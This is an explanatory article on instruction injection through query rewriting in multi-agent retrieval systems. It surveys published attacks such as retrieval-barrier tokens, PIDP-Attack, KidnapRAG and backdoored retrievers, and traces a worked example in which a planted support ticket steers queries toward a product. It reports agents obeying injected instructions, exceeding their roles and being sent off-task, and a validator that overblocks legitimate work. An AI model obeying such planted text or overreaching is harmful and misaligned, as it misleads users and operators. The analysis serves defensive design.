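# Instruction injection through query rewriting in multi-agent retrieval systems

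## What a query rewriter does and why it can be misled

Instruction injection through query rewriting is an attack on systems that answer questions from documents. In many of these systems, a language model rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries, and the rest of the system works from those queries. If that model also reads text from an outsider, such as a web page, an email or a customer's support ticket, the outsider can change the queries and so affect every component that uses them.

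These systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a document collection or the web. In the simplest version, software splits the documents into passages and stores each one with an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A retriever computes the question's embedding and picks the nearest passages. The language model then receives the question and the passages in one prompt and writes the answer. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement brittle in *SoK*, a survey of newer RAG designs. The results depend on how the user worded the question, and the system cannot search again with better words if the passages are poor.

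### Why systems rewrite the question

People often ask questions that make bad search queries. In a conversation about throat cancer, "Is it treatable?" is clear, but a search engine that receives only those three words has no information about what "it" refers to. In *Rewriting Conversational Utterances with Instructed Large Language Models*, Galimzhanova, Muntean and colleagues (2024) used a ChatGPT model to turn such follow-ups into standalone questions, here "Is throat cancer treatable?". On public test conversations, the share of searches whose top result was relevant was up to 31.7% higher than with earlier rewriting methods.

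Other questions ask for several things at once. Microsoft's overview of retrieval in Azure AI Search, a commercial search service, gives the example of someone who wants a hotel near the beach, with airport transport, within walking distance of vegetarian restaurants. A language model breaks this into subqueries, and the service runs them in parallel. Some questions also use wording that doesn't match the documents. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes a setting that rewrites queries automatically, turning a polite request for the height of the main office building into "primary office building height".

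PraisonAI's *Query Rewriter Agent*, the documentation of an open agent framework, lists most of the other variants developers can choose from. The rewriter can produce several paraphrases and search with all of them. It can add a broader "step-back" question to bring in background. It can also write a hypothetical document that would answer the question and search for real passages resembling it, a technique known as HyDE. In every variant, the system searches with text that a model wrote, either instead of the user's words or alongside them.

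Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave the pattern its early standard form, which they named Rewrite-Retrieve-Read. Write $x$ for the user's question, $x'$ for the rewritten query, $d$ for the retrieved passages and $y$ for the answer. Then:

- Rewrite: a model produces $x'$ from $x$. The output may be one query, several, or none if the question needs no search.
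- Retrieve: a search engine produces $d$ from $x'$.
- Read: a second model call produces $y$ from $d$ and $x$.

Their results explain why query rewriting caught on. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the model gave the exact reference answer 32.36% of the time without search. Searching with the raw question lowered that to 30.47%. Having a language model rewrite the query first raised it to 32.80%, and using a small model trained for rewriting raised it to 34.38%. These gains are modest and come from 2023 models, but rewriting also raised scores on the two other open-question sets they tried.

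Whether the reader receives the user's own question, $x$, or only the rewritten query, $x'$, matters for security. In the third step it receives $x$, and the reader prompt that Ma and colleagues print agrees with this, but their implementation notes use $x'$ instead. A reader that has $x$ can still answer the user's question or report that the passages don't fit it, while a reader that has only $x'$ can't check the rewritten query against the original.

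### What the rewriter reads

In the formula above, the rewriter reads only $x$, so only the user can mislead it. Current products and frameworks often give it other text as well, so the step is better written as $x' = R(x, c)$, where $R$ is the rewriter and $c$ is everything it reads besides the question. A system's exposure to injection depends largely on who can put text into $c$.

Conversation history is the most common addition. By default, Azure's service sends the query and the history to a language model, which plans the subqueries. The history usually contains the assistant's earlier answers as well as the user's questions, and those answers may repeat wording from the documents they draw on. One of the five prompts that Galimzhanova and colleagues tested included earlier answers to give the rewriter more context.

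Some systems also let retrieved passages shape the next search. Microsoft's *Set the retrieval reasoning effort (preview)* describes three levels for Azure. "Minimal" switches language-model planning off, and "low" is the default single pass just described. "Medium" can add one retry if the first results aren't relevant enough. The service then revises the query plan to take those results into account, and it may bring in other sources such as the web. Whoever wrote the first results can therefore influence the second query.

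The same path can be easy to overlook in code. LangChain's *Build a custom RAG agent with LangGraph*, a tutorial for a widely used agent framework, includes a step named for rewriting the question. That step looks safe because it reads only the user's first message. But its output goes into a running list of messages, and a different step reads the whole list to write the search query. By then the list includes passages that a grading step has just rejected as irrelevant. The prompts for grading and answering warn the model to treat documents as data and ignore instructions inside them, but the step that writes the search query has no such warning. The grading and answering steps also both receive the user's original question, which gives them a fixed reference that some designs lack.

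A document can also enter the rewriter's input because the user referred to it. Microsoft's documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot describes a user who asks Copilot to summarize an internal strategy paper on clean energy and find out whether another company has announced something similar. Copilot identifies "clean energy policy" as a major theme and adds the phrase to the web query. Here the document is supposed to influence the query, and the user would get a less useful answer if it didn't.

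Finally, some rewriters are agents with tools. PraisonAI's can search the web before it rewrites, and the model decides when to do so. A question about an unfamiliar company's products might lead it to look up the company first. In that case, $c$ can include a web page that anyone could have written, before the system has run any of its intended searches.

### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

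Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its author had no authority to give one. It is direct when the attacker types it into the chat and indirect when it is in content that the system reads. The distinction depends on where the text is at the time. A sentence that a customer types is user input, but once the company archives the ticket, it is part of a document that the system may retrieve for someone else.

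David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of indirect prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A recruiter's software asks a model to score CVs against a job description. An applicant with no access to the software hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies.

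Developers can prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field, by using parameterised queries. The program sends the command and the user's value to the database through separate channels, so the database never executes the value. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent. A prompt reaches the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which the model predicts the next token, and nothing in that operation marks some tokens as commands and others as material. He therefore describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using the system's authority on the outsider's behalf, and he expects that developers may never eliminate instruction injection as they did SQL injection.

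Developers try to separate instructions from data inside the prompt by wrapping documents in tags, labelling each message with a role such as "user" or "tool", and adding warnings like LangChain's. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these practices as useful but not as a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that human attackers and attacks that adapt to the defence routinely reach success rates approaching 100%, even on models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks. Labels therefore make accidental injection less likely, but developers can't rely on them to stop a deliberate attacker.

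The rewriter has another weakness that better labels would not fix, which is that its job is to let context change the query. Even if a future model never obeyed instructions found in a document, it would still take names, topics and search terms from that document, because the developer asked it to.

### A support assistant with one rewriter

As a running example, suppose a company that sells home routers has an assistant that answers customers' questions. One rewriter serves the whole system. Before writing any queries, it fetches the three archived support tickets most similar to the customer's question, to pick up the support staff's terms. It then writes one query for each of three agents, which search the company's policy documents, the ticket archive and the web. A drafting call combines their findings into a reply, and an answer checker compares the draft with the queries and the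 findings. If the checker rejects the draft, the rewriter writes a second set of queries with the first findings in its context. The assistant stores the customer's original question, but no component after the rewriter receives it.

One archived ticket, number 4471, is about a weak signal in upstairs rooms. The person who opened it added a line telling any assistant that reads the ticket to recommend a signal booster called the Veldo.

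In an ordinary case, a customer writes that her R2 router has dropped its connection every evening since the last update, and that she bought it three weeks ago. She then asks, "Can I still send it back, or is there a fix?" The three most similar tickets all concern dropped connections after an update, so ticket 4471 is not among them.

| Component | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | The conversation and three similar tickets, which mention "firmware 4.2" | Policy query: "return policy faulty R2 router three weeks after purchase". Ticket query: "R2 evening disconnects firmware 4.2 resolved". Web query: "R2 router firmware 4.2 connection drops fix" |
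| Policy-document agent | The policy query | Customers may return a faulty router within 30 days |
| Ticket-archive agent | The ticket query | Several customers had the fault, and installing version 4.2.1 ended it |
| Web-search agent | The web query | The manufacturer's page offers version 4.2.1, which corrects dropped connections |
| Drafting call | The three queries and the three findings | "You have nine days left to return it. Installing version 4.2.1 may solve the problem first." |
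| Answer checker | The draft, the queries and the findings | Accepted: the findings support each claim, and the draft covers all three queries |

The rewriter identified what "it" referred to and separated the return from the repair. It also added "firmware 4.2", a term from the archived tickets that the customer never used. The search worked well because the old tickets influenced the query.

### Two ways for the query to go wrong

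Suppose another customer complains of a weak signal, and ticket 4471 is among the three the rewriter reads. The rewriter may ignore the planted line. If it doesn't, the damage can take two forms that call for different defences.

A carried instruction is an injected instruction that remains an instruction in the rewritten query. The ticket query might cover weak signal on the R2 and then include a request that the reply recommend a Veldo. The agent that receives it reads the outsider's demand in a message from the system's own rewriter, with no sign that it began in a ticket. A person or filter inspecting the query could at least detect the instruction, since a search query has little reason to contain orders about the reply.

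The other is query steering, in which outside text changes what the query searches for but leaves no instruction in it. The web query might become "Veldo booster for R2 router weak signal", which looks like something a customer could have typed. The web-search agent works correctly and returns pages about the Veldo. Let $c_0$ be the rewriter's context $c$ with the outsider's text removed. The query has been steered if $R(x, c)$ searches for something different from $R(x, c_0)$. Differences in phrasing alone don't count, because a model may word the same search differently on each run.

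A small change to a query may be enough to steer the search results. Ma and colleagues give the example of a question about which film from 2000 features the song "All Star". The query 'movie "All Star" 2000' did not retrieve the answer, but '2000 movie "All Star" song' did. This is one case with one search engine, but it shows how much the results can depend on a word and its position.

A rewriter can also make mistakes with no attacker present, and these show roughly what steering would look like from the outside. In the cancer conversation, the user's third message was "Tell me about lung cancer." The model rewrote it as "Tell me about throat cancer." When the user then asked "What are its symptoms?", the rewritten query asked for the symptoms of throat cancer, and the next query was about the wrong disease too. Galimzhanova and colleagues had given the model its own earlier rewrites as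 context, so the first error could carry over into later ones. Each rewritten query is fluent and plausible, and the mistake is visible only when the query is compared with what the user typed.

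## How outside instructions get into a rewritten query

An outsider's text can change a query only if it reaches the rewriter or the query itself. Anyone who builds or reviews one of these systems should therefore start by listing every text the rewriter reads, who can write to it, and whether the rewriter needs it.

### Making the inventory

Outside instructions can also enter through the user's message, because people paste in emails, error logs and parts of web pages that they did not write and may not have read closely. The whole message reaches the model labelled as user input, so an instruction hidden in a pasted email has the same standing as the user's own request. Software can't reliably tell where the user's words end and the pasted text begins unless the interface has a separate field for pasted text.

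Conversation history can hide an outsider's text in a similar way. If an earlier answer quoted a ticket, the quoted text appears under the label "assistant", often with no record of where it came from. A filter that checks only newly retrieved documents would miss that text.

Passages from one search round can also shape the next, as they do in Azure's "medium" setting and in the LangChain tutorial. The risk is greater when the system searches the web, where anyone can publish, than when it searches an internal policy folder that only staff can edit.

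Whoever supplied the retriever that picks these passages also belongs in the inventory, because an attacker can influence a search without planting any document. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, trained retrievers to rank useless passages above useful ones when a question contains a trigger, which can be an ordinary word such as "author". A company could download such a retriever, run it over its own clean documents and see normal results on most questions. The search agent writes each new query from what it has read so far, so bad passages in one round can lead to bad queries in the next. On HotpotQA, one compromised retriever produced an F1 score (which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer) of 53.99 without the trigger and 25.62 with it. Those scores measure final answers, so the effect on the wording of later queries is an inference from how the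 agent works.

Some assistants also keep notes about a user or a past task, called stored memory, which the software loads into later conversations. If a model writes a note while reading a planted instruction, the note may repeat the instruction. The instruction can then reach conversations in which nobody retrieves the original document, and deleting the document would not remove it from the note.

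Prompt templates are easy to overlook as a source of outside instructions because developers think of them as their own text, but many people copy them from GitHub, Reddit and similar sites. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) exploited this habit in *AIP*. The attacker publishes a template that looks like useful guidance, such as a request for affordable medicines, and plants documents that share its phrasing. When someone adds the template to a question on the targeted subject, the combined text lies closer to the planted documents and the retriever returns them. The attacker tunes the template so that questions on other subjects still get normal results, which gives users little reason to distrust it. The paper reports success rates of up to 95.23%. Here the template goes straight to the retriever with the question. A template in a rewriter's prompt would first have to influence the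 wording of the query, so that figure may not carry over.

Finally, other software may edit the question before it reaches the rewriter, or edit the query afterwards. Browser plugins, gateways, translation services and logging tools can all sit on this path. A diagram of the retrieval system may omit them because other teams or suppliers run them.

The table below lists the inputs for the router company's assistant. The third column matters because an attacker can use some of them only after a retriever has selected the planted text.

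| Input | Who can write into it | Does a retriever have to select the text first? | Does the rewriter need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's message | The customer, and the author of anything the customer pastes | No | Yes |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | The customer and, through quoted passages, the authors of tickets and web pages | For quoted passages, yes, in an earlier turn | It needs the customer's turns, and sometimes the assistant's answers to work out what "it" means |
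| Three similar archived tickets | Anyone who has opened a ticket | Yes | No. They only supply the support staff's terms |
| First findings (second round only) | Staff for policies, customers for tickets, anyone for web pages | Yes | In part. It needs to know what the first round failed to find |
| Stored memory | Nobody, because this assistant keeps none | Not applicable | No |
| The rewriter's prompt template | The company's developers, or whoever wrote a template they copied | No | Yes |
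| Software that handles the question or query in transit | The suppliers and administrators of the chat window, gateway and logging tools | No | No. It should pass the text on unchanged |

The archived tickets are the weakest entry point. A glossary maintained by the support team could supply the same terms without letting customers write into the rewriter's prompt. The findings from the first search are harder to remove, because a second search that ignored them would probably repeat the first one's mistakes.

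### The retrieval barrier

An attacker who plants a document has to get a retriever to choose it over everything else in the collection. Chang, Bao and colleagues point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that earlier experiments often skipped this step. Some had the user ask about the "latest email", which was the malicious one, and others used a collection that contained only one malicious text.

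Chang and colleagues tested the step on 11 public document collections, with 100 ordinary questions from each. For every question, they planted one text containing an instruction and checked whether it appeared among the top five results. A text containing only the instruction never did. They then added a few tokens before the instruction, chosen to move the text's embedding close to that of the expected question. With five to ten such tokens, the planted text reached the top five almost every time in seven of the collections. In two harder collections, it took about 15 tokens for the success rate to pass 80%. The attack required access to the embedding model through its public interface, but not to its internal parameters, and cost as little as $0.21 per targeted question.

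The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack always worked in a small medical collection where the fifth-best genuine result was only loosely related to the question. It failed more often where many genuine documents were close matches. Knowing which embedding model the system uses also helps an attacker. In a test on a collection of financial questions, strings built for other models worked against OpenAI's embedding model at most 30% of the time.

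The barrier is therefore low for an attacker who prepares, though it can stop a careless one. It may be even lower for ticket 4471, because the ticket is a real complaint about weak signal with one extra line, while the text that never reached the top five was a general instruction unrelated to any subject. The complaint makes the ticket similar to other customers' questions about weak signal, so the attacker needs no special tokens. The main obstacle is that the rewriter reads only three tickets, so ticket 4471 has to compete with others about the same problem.

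The planted text also has to match the right query. The router assistant fetches archived tickets using the customer's own words, before any rewriting, so an attacker who wants to reach the rewriter through a ticket must predict what customers will ask. This isn't difficult for a common fault. To get a web page into the second round, the attacker must instead predict what the rewriter will search for.

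A planted text that gets through can do serious harm. Chang and colleagues describe a multi-agent system running on GPT-4o, in which a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic. A single poisoned email led the system to leak the user's private access keys in about 80% of attempts. That result concerns what agents do with a retrieved text and doesn't show the instruction passing through a rewritten query.

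### What a rewriter can do with an instruction

Suppose that ticket 4471 has cleared the barrier, and the rewriter is reading the line that tells assistants to recommend the Veldo booster. There are four possible outcomes:

- Copy: the rewriter repeats the instruction in its output, which makes it a carried instruction.
- Obey: the rewriter acts on the instruction as far as it can. It can't recommend a product to the customer, because it only writes queries, but it can search for the Veldo. This is query steering.
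- Turn it into a search topic: the rewriter takes the line as information about what helped other customers and adds "Veldo" as a useful term, just as it added "firmware 4.2" in the ordinary case. This is also query steering.
- Drop: the rewriter searches for "R2 router weak signal upstairs", as it would have done without the line.

A model can produce the same query whether it obeys the planted instruction or only uses it as a topic, so the output alone doesn't show which happened. The difference matters when choosing a defence, because training a model to ignore instructions in documents should make it obey less often but doesn't teach it to leave out a product name that looks relevant. A tester can separate the two causes by replacing the planted line with a plain remark that mentions the Veldo. If the query changes just as much, the instruction didn't cause the change.

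One call to the rewriter can also have a different outcome for each query. The router assistant's rewriter might drop the line from the policy query, copy it into the ticket query and add "Veldo" to the web query. Checking only one of these queries would miss what happened in the other two. A language model's output also varies from run to run, so a line the rewriter drops in testing may appear in a query later.

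Some instructions belong in the query, so a rewriter can't just remove everything that looks like one. A customer with weak signal might write, "Please don't suggest buying anything." The agents need to know that, and a good rewriter should pass it on. The planted line has a similar form and concerns the same subject. The two differ in who wrote them, and the rewriter may have no reliable record of that.

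The form of the rewriter's output affects how easily an instruction can get into it. A ten-word search query has little room for one, but the hypothetical document that a HyDE rewriter produces has much more, and a sentence recommending a product would not look out of place there.

### Why rewriting is not a reliable filter

Rewriting a query cuts greetings, repetition and irrelevant detail, so a developer might hope that it also removes whatever an attacker has added. The developer might also hope that the reworded query will no longer match documents that an attacker has prepared for the original wording.

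In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the second idea. Their attack splits a false claim between two passages, neither of which states it outright. In their example, one passage says Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and the other says the same team won that tournament and the 2018 World Cup. A model that reads both may conclude that Argentina won the World Cup, which France won. The attack works only if the retriever returns both passages.

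The researchers wrote two passages to match each original question, then searched with five rewritten versions of the question. Rewriting gave no visible protection. Contriever, a widely used retriever, returned both passages for 100% of the rewritten questions on two datasets and 99.8% on a third. In another of their tests, apparently with the original questions, Contriever returned both passages only 95% of the time on the third dataset.

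The result makes sense because a good rewrite keeps the question's meaning and most of its important words. The poisoned passages repeat the question at the top and list its keywords at the end, so they still match the rewritten query. A rewrite different enough to stop matching them might also stop matching the useful documents.

Zhang and colleagues showed that poisoned pages can survive a change in the query, but the rewriter in their test read nothing that an attacker had written. The test therefore doesn't measure whether an instruction in the rewriter's input survives into its output. How often rewriters copy, obey or drop such instructions remains an open question, and the rate probably varies with the model, the prompt and the length of the output.

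### Adding text to the query in transit

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIDP-Attack*, studied what happens when outside text is already in the query. The attacker controls something on the query's path, such as a browser plugin or a gateway, and uses it to add a short piece of text to the end of every question. The attacker also places a few poisoned passages in the document collection. Write $q$ for the user's question and $S$ for a different question chosen by the attacker. The system then works from

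$$q' = q \oplus \delta(S),$$

where $\delta(S)$ is the added text and $\oplus$ means joining one text to the end of another. The added text contains $S$ together with an instruction to answer it.

The addition moves the query's embedding towards passages about $S$, so the retriever finds the attacker's passages, each of which begins with $S$. The language model then receives the instruction in the query along with passages that support a wrong answer to $S$. The attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask, because the same addition works for any question.

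Wang and colleagues tried the attack on eight models and three sets of questions. They placed five poisoned passages in the collection and retrieved five passages per question. An attempt counted as a success only if the exact wrong answer appeared in the reply. Success rates were 96% to 100% on Natural Questions, 97% to 100% on HotpotQA and about 89% to 99% on MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that prepares separate passages for each question, reached 77% to 100% on the same tests.

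These high figures partly reflect the experiment's design. The attacker planted as many passages as the system retrieved, so the model often received almost nothing else; on Natural Questions, about 99% of the retrieved passages were the attacker's. When the system retrieved ten passages per MS MARCO question instead of five, success with one model fell from 97% to 82%. Wang and colleagues also used only one target question for each of the three datasets. The attack almost completely failed against some models outside the main comparison, especially those that tend to refuse requests.

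In a smaller test that is more relevant to query steering, Wang and colleagues left the document collection clean and only added text to the query. They used a loose standard, counting a reply as affected if it contained the wrong answer or even one significant word from $S$. On Natural Questions, replies were affected in 90% of attempts with Llama 3.1 8B, 68% with Qwen2 7B and 2% with Qwen2.5 7B. When the models received the altered question but no retrieved passages, the rate was zero for all three. On this dataset, the change of subject seems to depend on what the altered query retrieved. On HotpotQA, however, Qwen2 7B's replies were affected more often without retrieval than with it.

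The system in these tests has no rewriter. PIDP-Attack therefore closely matches a setup where compromised software edits the query after rewriting, because the added text then goes straight to the agents. If the software edits the customer's question before rewriting, the rewriter could copy, obey, reuse or drop the added text. Wang and colleagues mention query rewriting as a possible defence they would like to study, but they don't report testing it.

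### When a retrieved page supplies the next query

In the experiments so far, a rewriter either worked from clean questions or was absent. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem, because in its attack a model reads an outsider's page and then writes the query that the page suggests. The attack targets agents that search repeatedly and read the results of each search before deciding what to look for next.

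The attacker publishes three kinds of documents. The first is a bait document that matches one of the agent's likely searches. In it, the attacker claims that something is wrong with the original question and recommends a new search on an invented subject. Since nobody else has written about that subject, the new search finds only the attacker's pages. In linking documents, the attacker then recommends further searches to keep the agent away from the user's question. The last document contains an instruction to give the attacker's chosen answer.

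In one example from Choi and colleagues, a user asked whether two plants were both orchids. Under two older attacks, the agent noticed something odd in the first results and went on to look up the second plant. But after reading the bait document, it searched for a quotation by a person who doesn't exist. It stayed on that subject for its next four searches and then gave the attacker's answer.

Choi and colleagues ran the attack on two agent designs, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and searching, and WebThinker, which is built for models trained to reason at length. They compared the attack with seven others on 100 questions from each of three datasets. Every attack could use five documents per search query, and each document began with that query to help the retriever find it. The table gives the HotpotQA results. A reply counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, and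 an attack succeeds if the reply contains the attacker's chosen phrase.

| Agent and model | Correct without attack | Correct under KidnapRAG | KidnapRAG success | Range across chain lengths | Best of the seven other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.35 |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.46–0.64 | 0.16 |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.19–0.51 | 0.04 |
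| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.03–0.23 | 0.09 |

The success figures are for the best of five versions of the attack, which use zero to four linking steps. A real attacker wouldn't know in advance which version would work best, so the range across all five is a fairer measure. The advantage over other attacks is large for Llama but small for Qwen2.5, and it was statistically clear in nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

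Choi and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see what each contributed. Without the final document, which dictated the reply, the attacker's phrase never appeared. But Llama still answered only 18% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% when there was no attack, so leading the search away from the question was enough to ruin most of its answers. QwQ was much more resistant to this version and still answered 61% correctly. Much of the attack's success depended on the sequence of queries. When Choi and colleagues merged all three roles into a single document, success fell to 19% for Llama and 6% for QwQ.

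The same gradual approach makes the attack harder to notice. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of Qwen2.5's reasoning traces under KidnapRAG, but more than 90% of its traces under each of the other attacks compared. This is a weak test of security because the tool is designed to detect harmful content, not manipulated searches. Still, the result shows why a system that checks only for harmful content could miss a steered query.

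Defences in the prompt gave mixed results. Spotlighting, which marks retrieved text so that the model can recognise it as data, reduced the attack success rate against Llama from 64% to 22%. Reminding the model of its task after the retrieved text made no difference for Llama, where the rate was 66%, but reduced the rate for QwQ from 51% to 18%. A developer can't assume that a reminder that protects one model will protect another.

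Several test conditions favoured the attacker. In the main tests, Choi and colleagues let the attacker see the agent's search queries and prepare documents for each one. Some public assistants display their searches, but many company systems don't. Hiding the queries gave limited protection. In tests on WebThinker, it lowered the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 51% to 38% with QwQ, but the rate stayed at 23% with DeepSeek-R1. The attacker's documents were also certain to be in the collection, whereas on the open web a search engine must index a new page before it can compete with established sites. WebThinker retrieved five documents per search, so the attacker's five could fill the results.

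The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may be better at ignoring instructions in web pages, but that would not necessarily protect them against false information. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that plants two passages and leaves the model to draw the false conclusion itself. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 88% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash and only 46% with the much smaller Llama 2 7B. The researchers suggest that stronger models are better at connecting the two passages. If so, a more capable rewriter might obey fewer instructions and still base its next query on a false claim it inferred from several sources.

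The router assistant's closest equivalent to KidnapRAG is the second round of queries, which the rewriter writes after seeing the first findings. The match isn't exact, because Choi and colleagues tested single agents that searched, read and answered by themselves. They also changed WebThinker to read retrieved documents in full instead of shortened versions. The router assistant's rewriter sees only what the web-search agent returns. If that is a brief finding, such as the version number of a software update, most of a bait document would never reach the rewriter. If the agent passes on whole pages, the rewriter will read any search a page recommends just before writing three new queries.

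## What one bad query does to the agents that use it

A customer with an R2 router gets almost no signal in his upstairs bedrooms. He asks the support assistant, "Is this covered by the warranty, or is there a setting I can change?" The rewriter reads ticket 4471 along with two other tickets. It drops the planted line from the policy query but copies it into the ticket query, and it searches the web for the Veldo instead of the router's settings. The reply depends on what each later component does with its input.

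| Component | Receives | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-document agent | "R2 router warranty weak signal" | It returns the correct warranty terms |
| Ticket-archive agent | A search for weak signal on the R2, then a request that the reply recommend a Veldo | It may add the recommendation to its finding, as though earlier tickets supported it |
| Web-search agent | "Veldo booster for R2 router weak signal" | It returns pages about the Veldo and nothing about settings |
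| Drafting call | The three queries and the three findings | It explains the warranty, recommends a Veldo and mentions no setting |
| Answer checker | The draft, the queries and the findings | It accepts the draft, which covers all three queries and agrees with the findings |

Only the ticket-archive agent receives an instruction. Even if it ignores that instruction, the customer probably gets much the same reply, because the web-search agent, the drafting call and the checker all process their input correctly.

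### How each kind of agent fails

A retriever only compares the query with stored passages, so it can't obey an instruction carried into the query, but the instruction's words still affect which passages it returns. In PIDP-Attack, text added to a question brought up passages about another subject, and a request to recommend a Veldo could do the same in the ticket archive. A retriever also gives little sign that anything is wrong, because it returns the nearest passages even if none is close.

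Ordinary rewriting errors have similar effects. *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) analyzes 60 failed searches that involved no attacker. In one, a question about dropping a university course became a query about medical withdrawal, although a relevant document covered the deadlines for adding and dropping courses. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) traces 200 wrong answers from another system to their causes, attributing 12% to query processing and 32.5% to failed retrieval. An attacker could make query errors more common and choose what the wrong queries search for.

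Agents that write answers can fail by following an instruction carried in the query. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that subordinate agents follow instructions from an orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, without verifying them on their own. The rewriter in the router assistant has a similar position. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) had a compromised agent put instructions in its messages to other agents. They tested three models from 2024, and with the most vulnerable one, the receiving agent went beyond its permitted role in 36% of attempts.

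Newer models may be harder to command in this way. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted files for two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to read. Explicit instructions to automated readers never worked in their tests, but forged records that stated something false often did. Query steering may therefore now be the greater danger, though the tests only covered instructions in files. A downstream agent has less reason to distrust its own system's rewriter than a file, so an instruction carried in a rewritten query might succeed where one planted in a file fails.

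An answerer can also go wrong when it has good evidence of its own. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions from five test sets and the evidence needed to answer them, then compared their answers with and without a message from an earlier agent. Of 2,667 questions that the models answered correctly without the message, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong with it. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and test set. About 90% of the errors that the researchers could classify occurred when the earlier agent was wrong.

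The models usually copied the specific mistake in the message. Gong and colleagues audited 82 of these errors and found that 77 matched the earlier agent's wrong answer. Labeling the message "unverified tool output" made no clear difference, and neither did telling the model to prioritize its evidence. These messages were draft answers, whereas a rewritten query normally contains no answer, so the figures apply better to the findings passed to the drafting call than to the queries. The figures suggest that one sound finding from the policy agent may not outweigh a bad one from the web.

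Some systems also have a router, a component that reads a query and decides which agent should handle it. If the support company added one, the query about the Veldo might go to a sales agent instead of a technician's assistant. The customer would then get a different kind of answer from an agent with different tools and permissions. Paul and Nandy used injected instructions to make an orchestrator send tasks to the wrong agent, and succeeded in 32% of attempts with the most vulnerable model. In their example, work that needed a compliance check went to a code-writing agent without such safeguards. They didn't test a query that had only changed subject, but a router that correctly classifies a steered query would send it to the wrong agent even if the query contained no instruction.

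A query can also do damage by leaving something out. If the rewriter's list has no subquestion about settings, no agent looks them up. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. When they had a planning agent announce that the work was already complete, the system carried out less than half of its plan in 81% to 86% of attempts.

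The router assistant's answer checker can miss these failures because it tests whether the draft $y$ answers the rewritten query $x'$, rather than the user's original one, and whether the findings $d$ support $y$. Even a perfectly accurate checker would therefore approve the reply about the Veldo.

Researchers do not appear to have tested a checker that sees only the rewritten query. In the closest experiments, checkers had more information and still performed poorly. Bappy and colleagues' system had several reviewing stages, yet it recovered from no more than 22% of successful attacks of any type, and from fewer than 10% of successful prompt injections. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) put a forged approval in a retrieved document and asked a validating agent to judge 60 tasks. The agent approved none of the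 unsafe tasks, but it also blocked 49% to 59% of the legitimate ones, apparently because the forged approval looked suspicious. A carried instruction might provoke the same reaction, but a steered query contains nothing so conspicuous.

### Why a shared rewriter makes agents fail together

The router assistant's agents all depend on a single call to the rewriter. A simple calculation shows how this changes the pattern of failures. Suppose the company adds a fourth search agent, and let

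- $r$ be the probability that the rewriter's output is bad on a given run, and
- $p$ be the probability that any one agent goes wrong when the output is bad.

An agent may be unaffected by a bad output because its own query happens to be sound, or because it ignores an instruction carried in the output. This example uses the illustrative values $r = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, and assumes that once the output is bad, each agent goes wrong independently of the others.

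With one shared rewriter, nothing goes wrong in 90% of runs. In the other 10%, all four agents escape with probability $0.5^4 = 0.0625$, and all four go wrong with the same probability. Therefore

$$P(\text{at least one}) = r\,[1-(1-p)^4] = 0.1 \times 0.9375 \approx 9.4\%,$$

$$P(\text{all four}) = r\,p^4 = 0.1 \times 0.0625 \approx 0.63\%.$$

Now give each agent its own rewriter, and suppose that the four rewriters fail independently. Each agent then goes wrong with probability $rp = 0.05$, whatever happens to the others, so

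$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-rp)^4 \approx 18.5\%,$$

$$P(\text{all four}) = (rp)^4 \approx 0.0006\%.$$

| Outcome of a run | One shared rewriter | Four independent rewriters |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent goes wrong | 9.4% | 18.5% |
| At least three agents go wrong | 3.1% | 0.05% |
| All four agents go wrong | 0.63% | 0.0006% |
| Average number of agents that go wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average is the same in both designs. Sharing a rewriter halves the number of runs in which anything goes wrong, which is an advantage if one bad finding is enough to spoil a reply. It also leaves the developer only one component to protect. But it makes a failure of all four agents a thousand times more likely.

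Sharing a query rewriter matters because many systems treat agreement between agents as a sign that an answer is right. Suppose four agents answer the same question, and the system accepts any answer that at least three of them give. If the agents that go wrong all reach the same wrong answer, the system accepts it about once in 2,000 runs with independent rewriters and once in 32 with a shared one. Agents making random mistakes would seldom all reach the same wrong answer, but an attacker wants every agent to reach the same conclusion.

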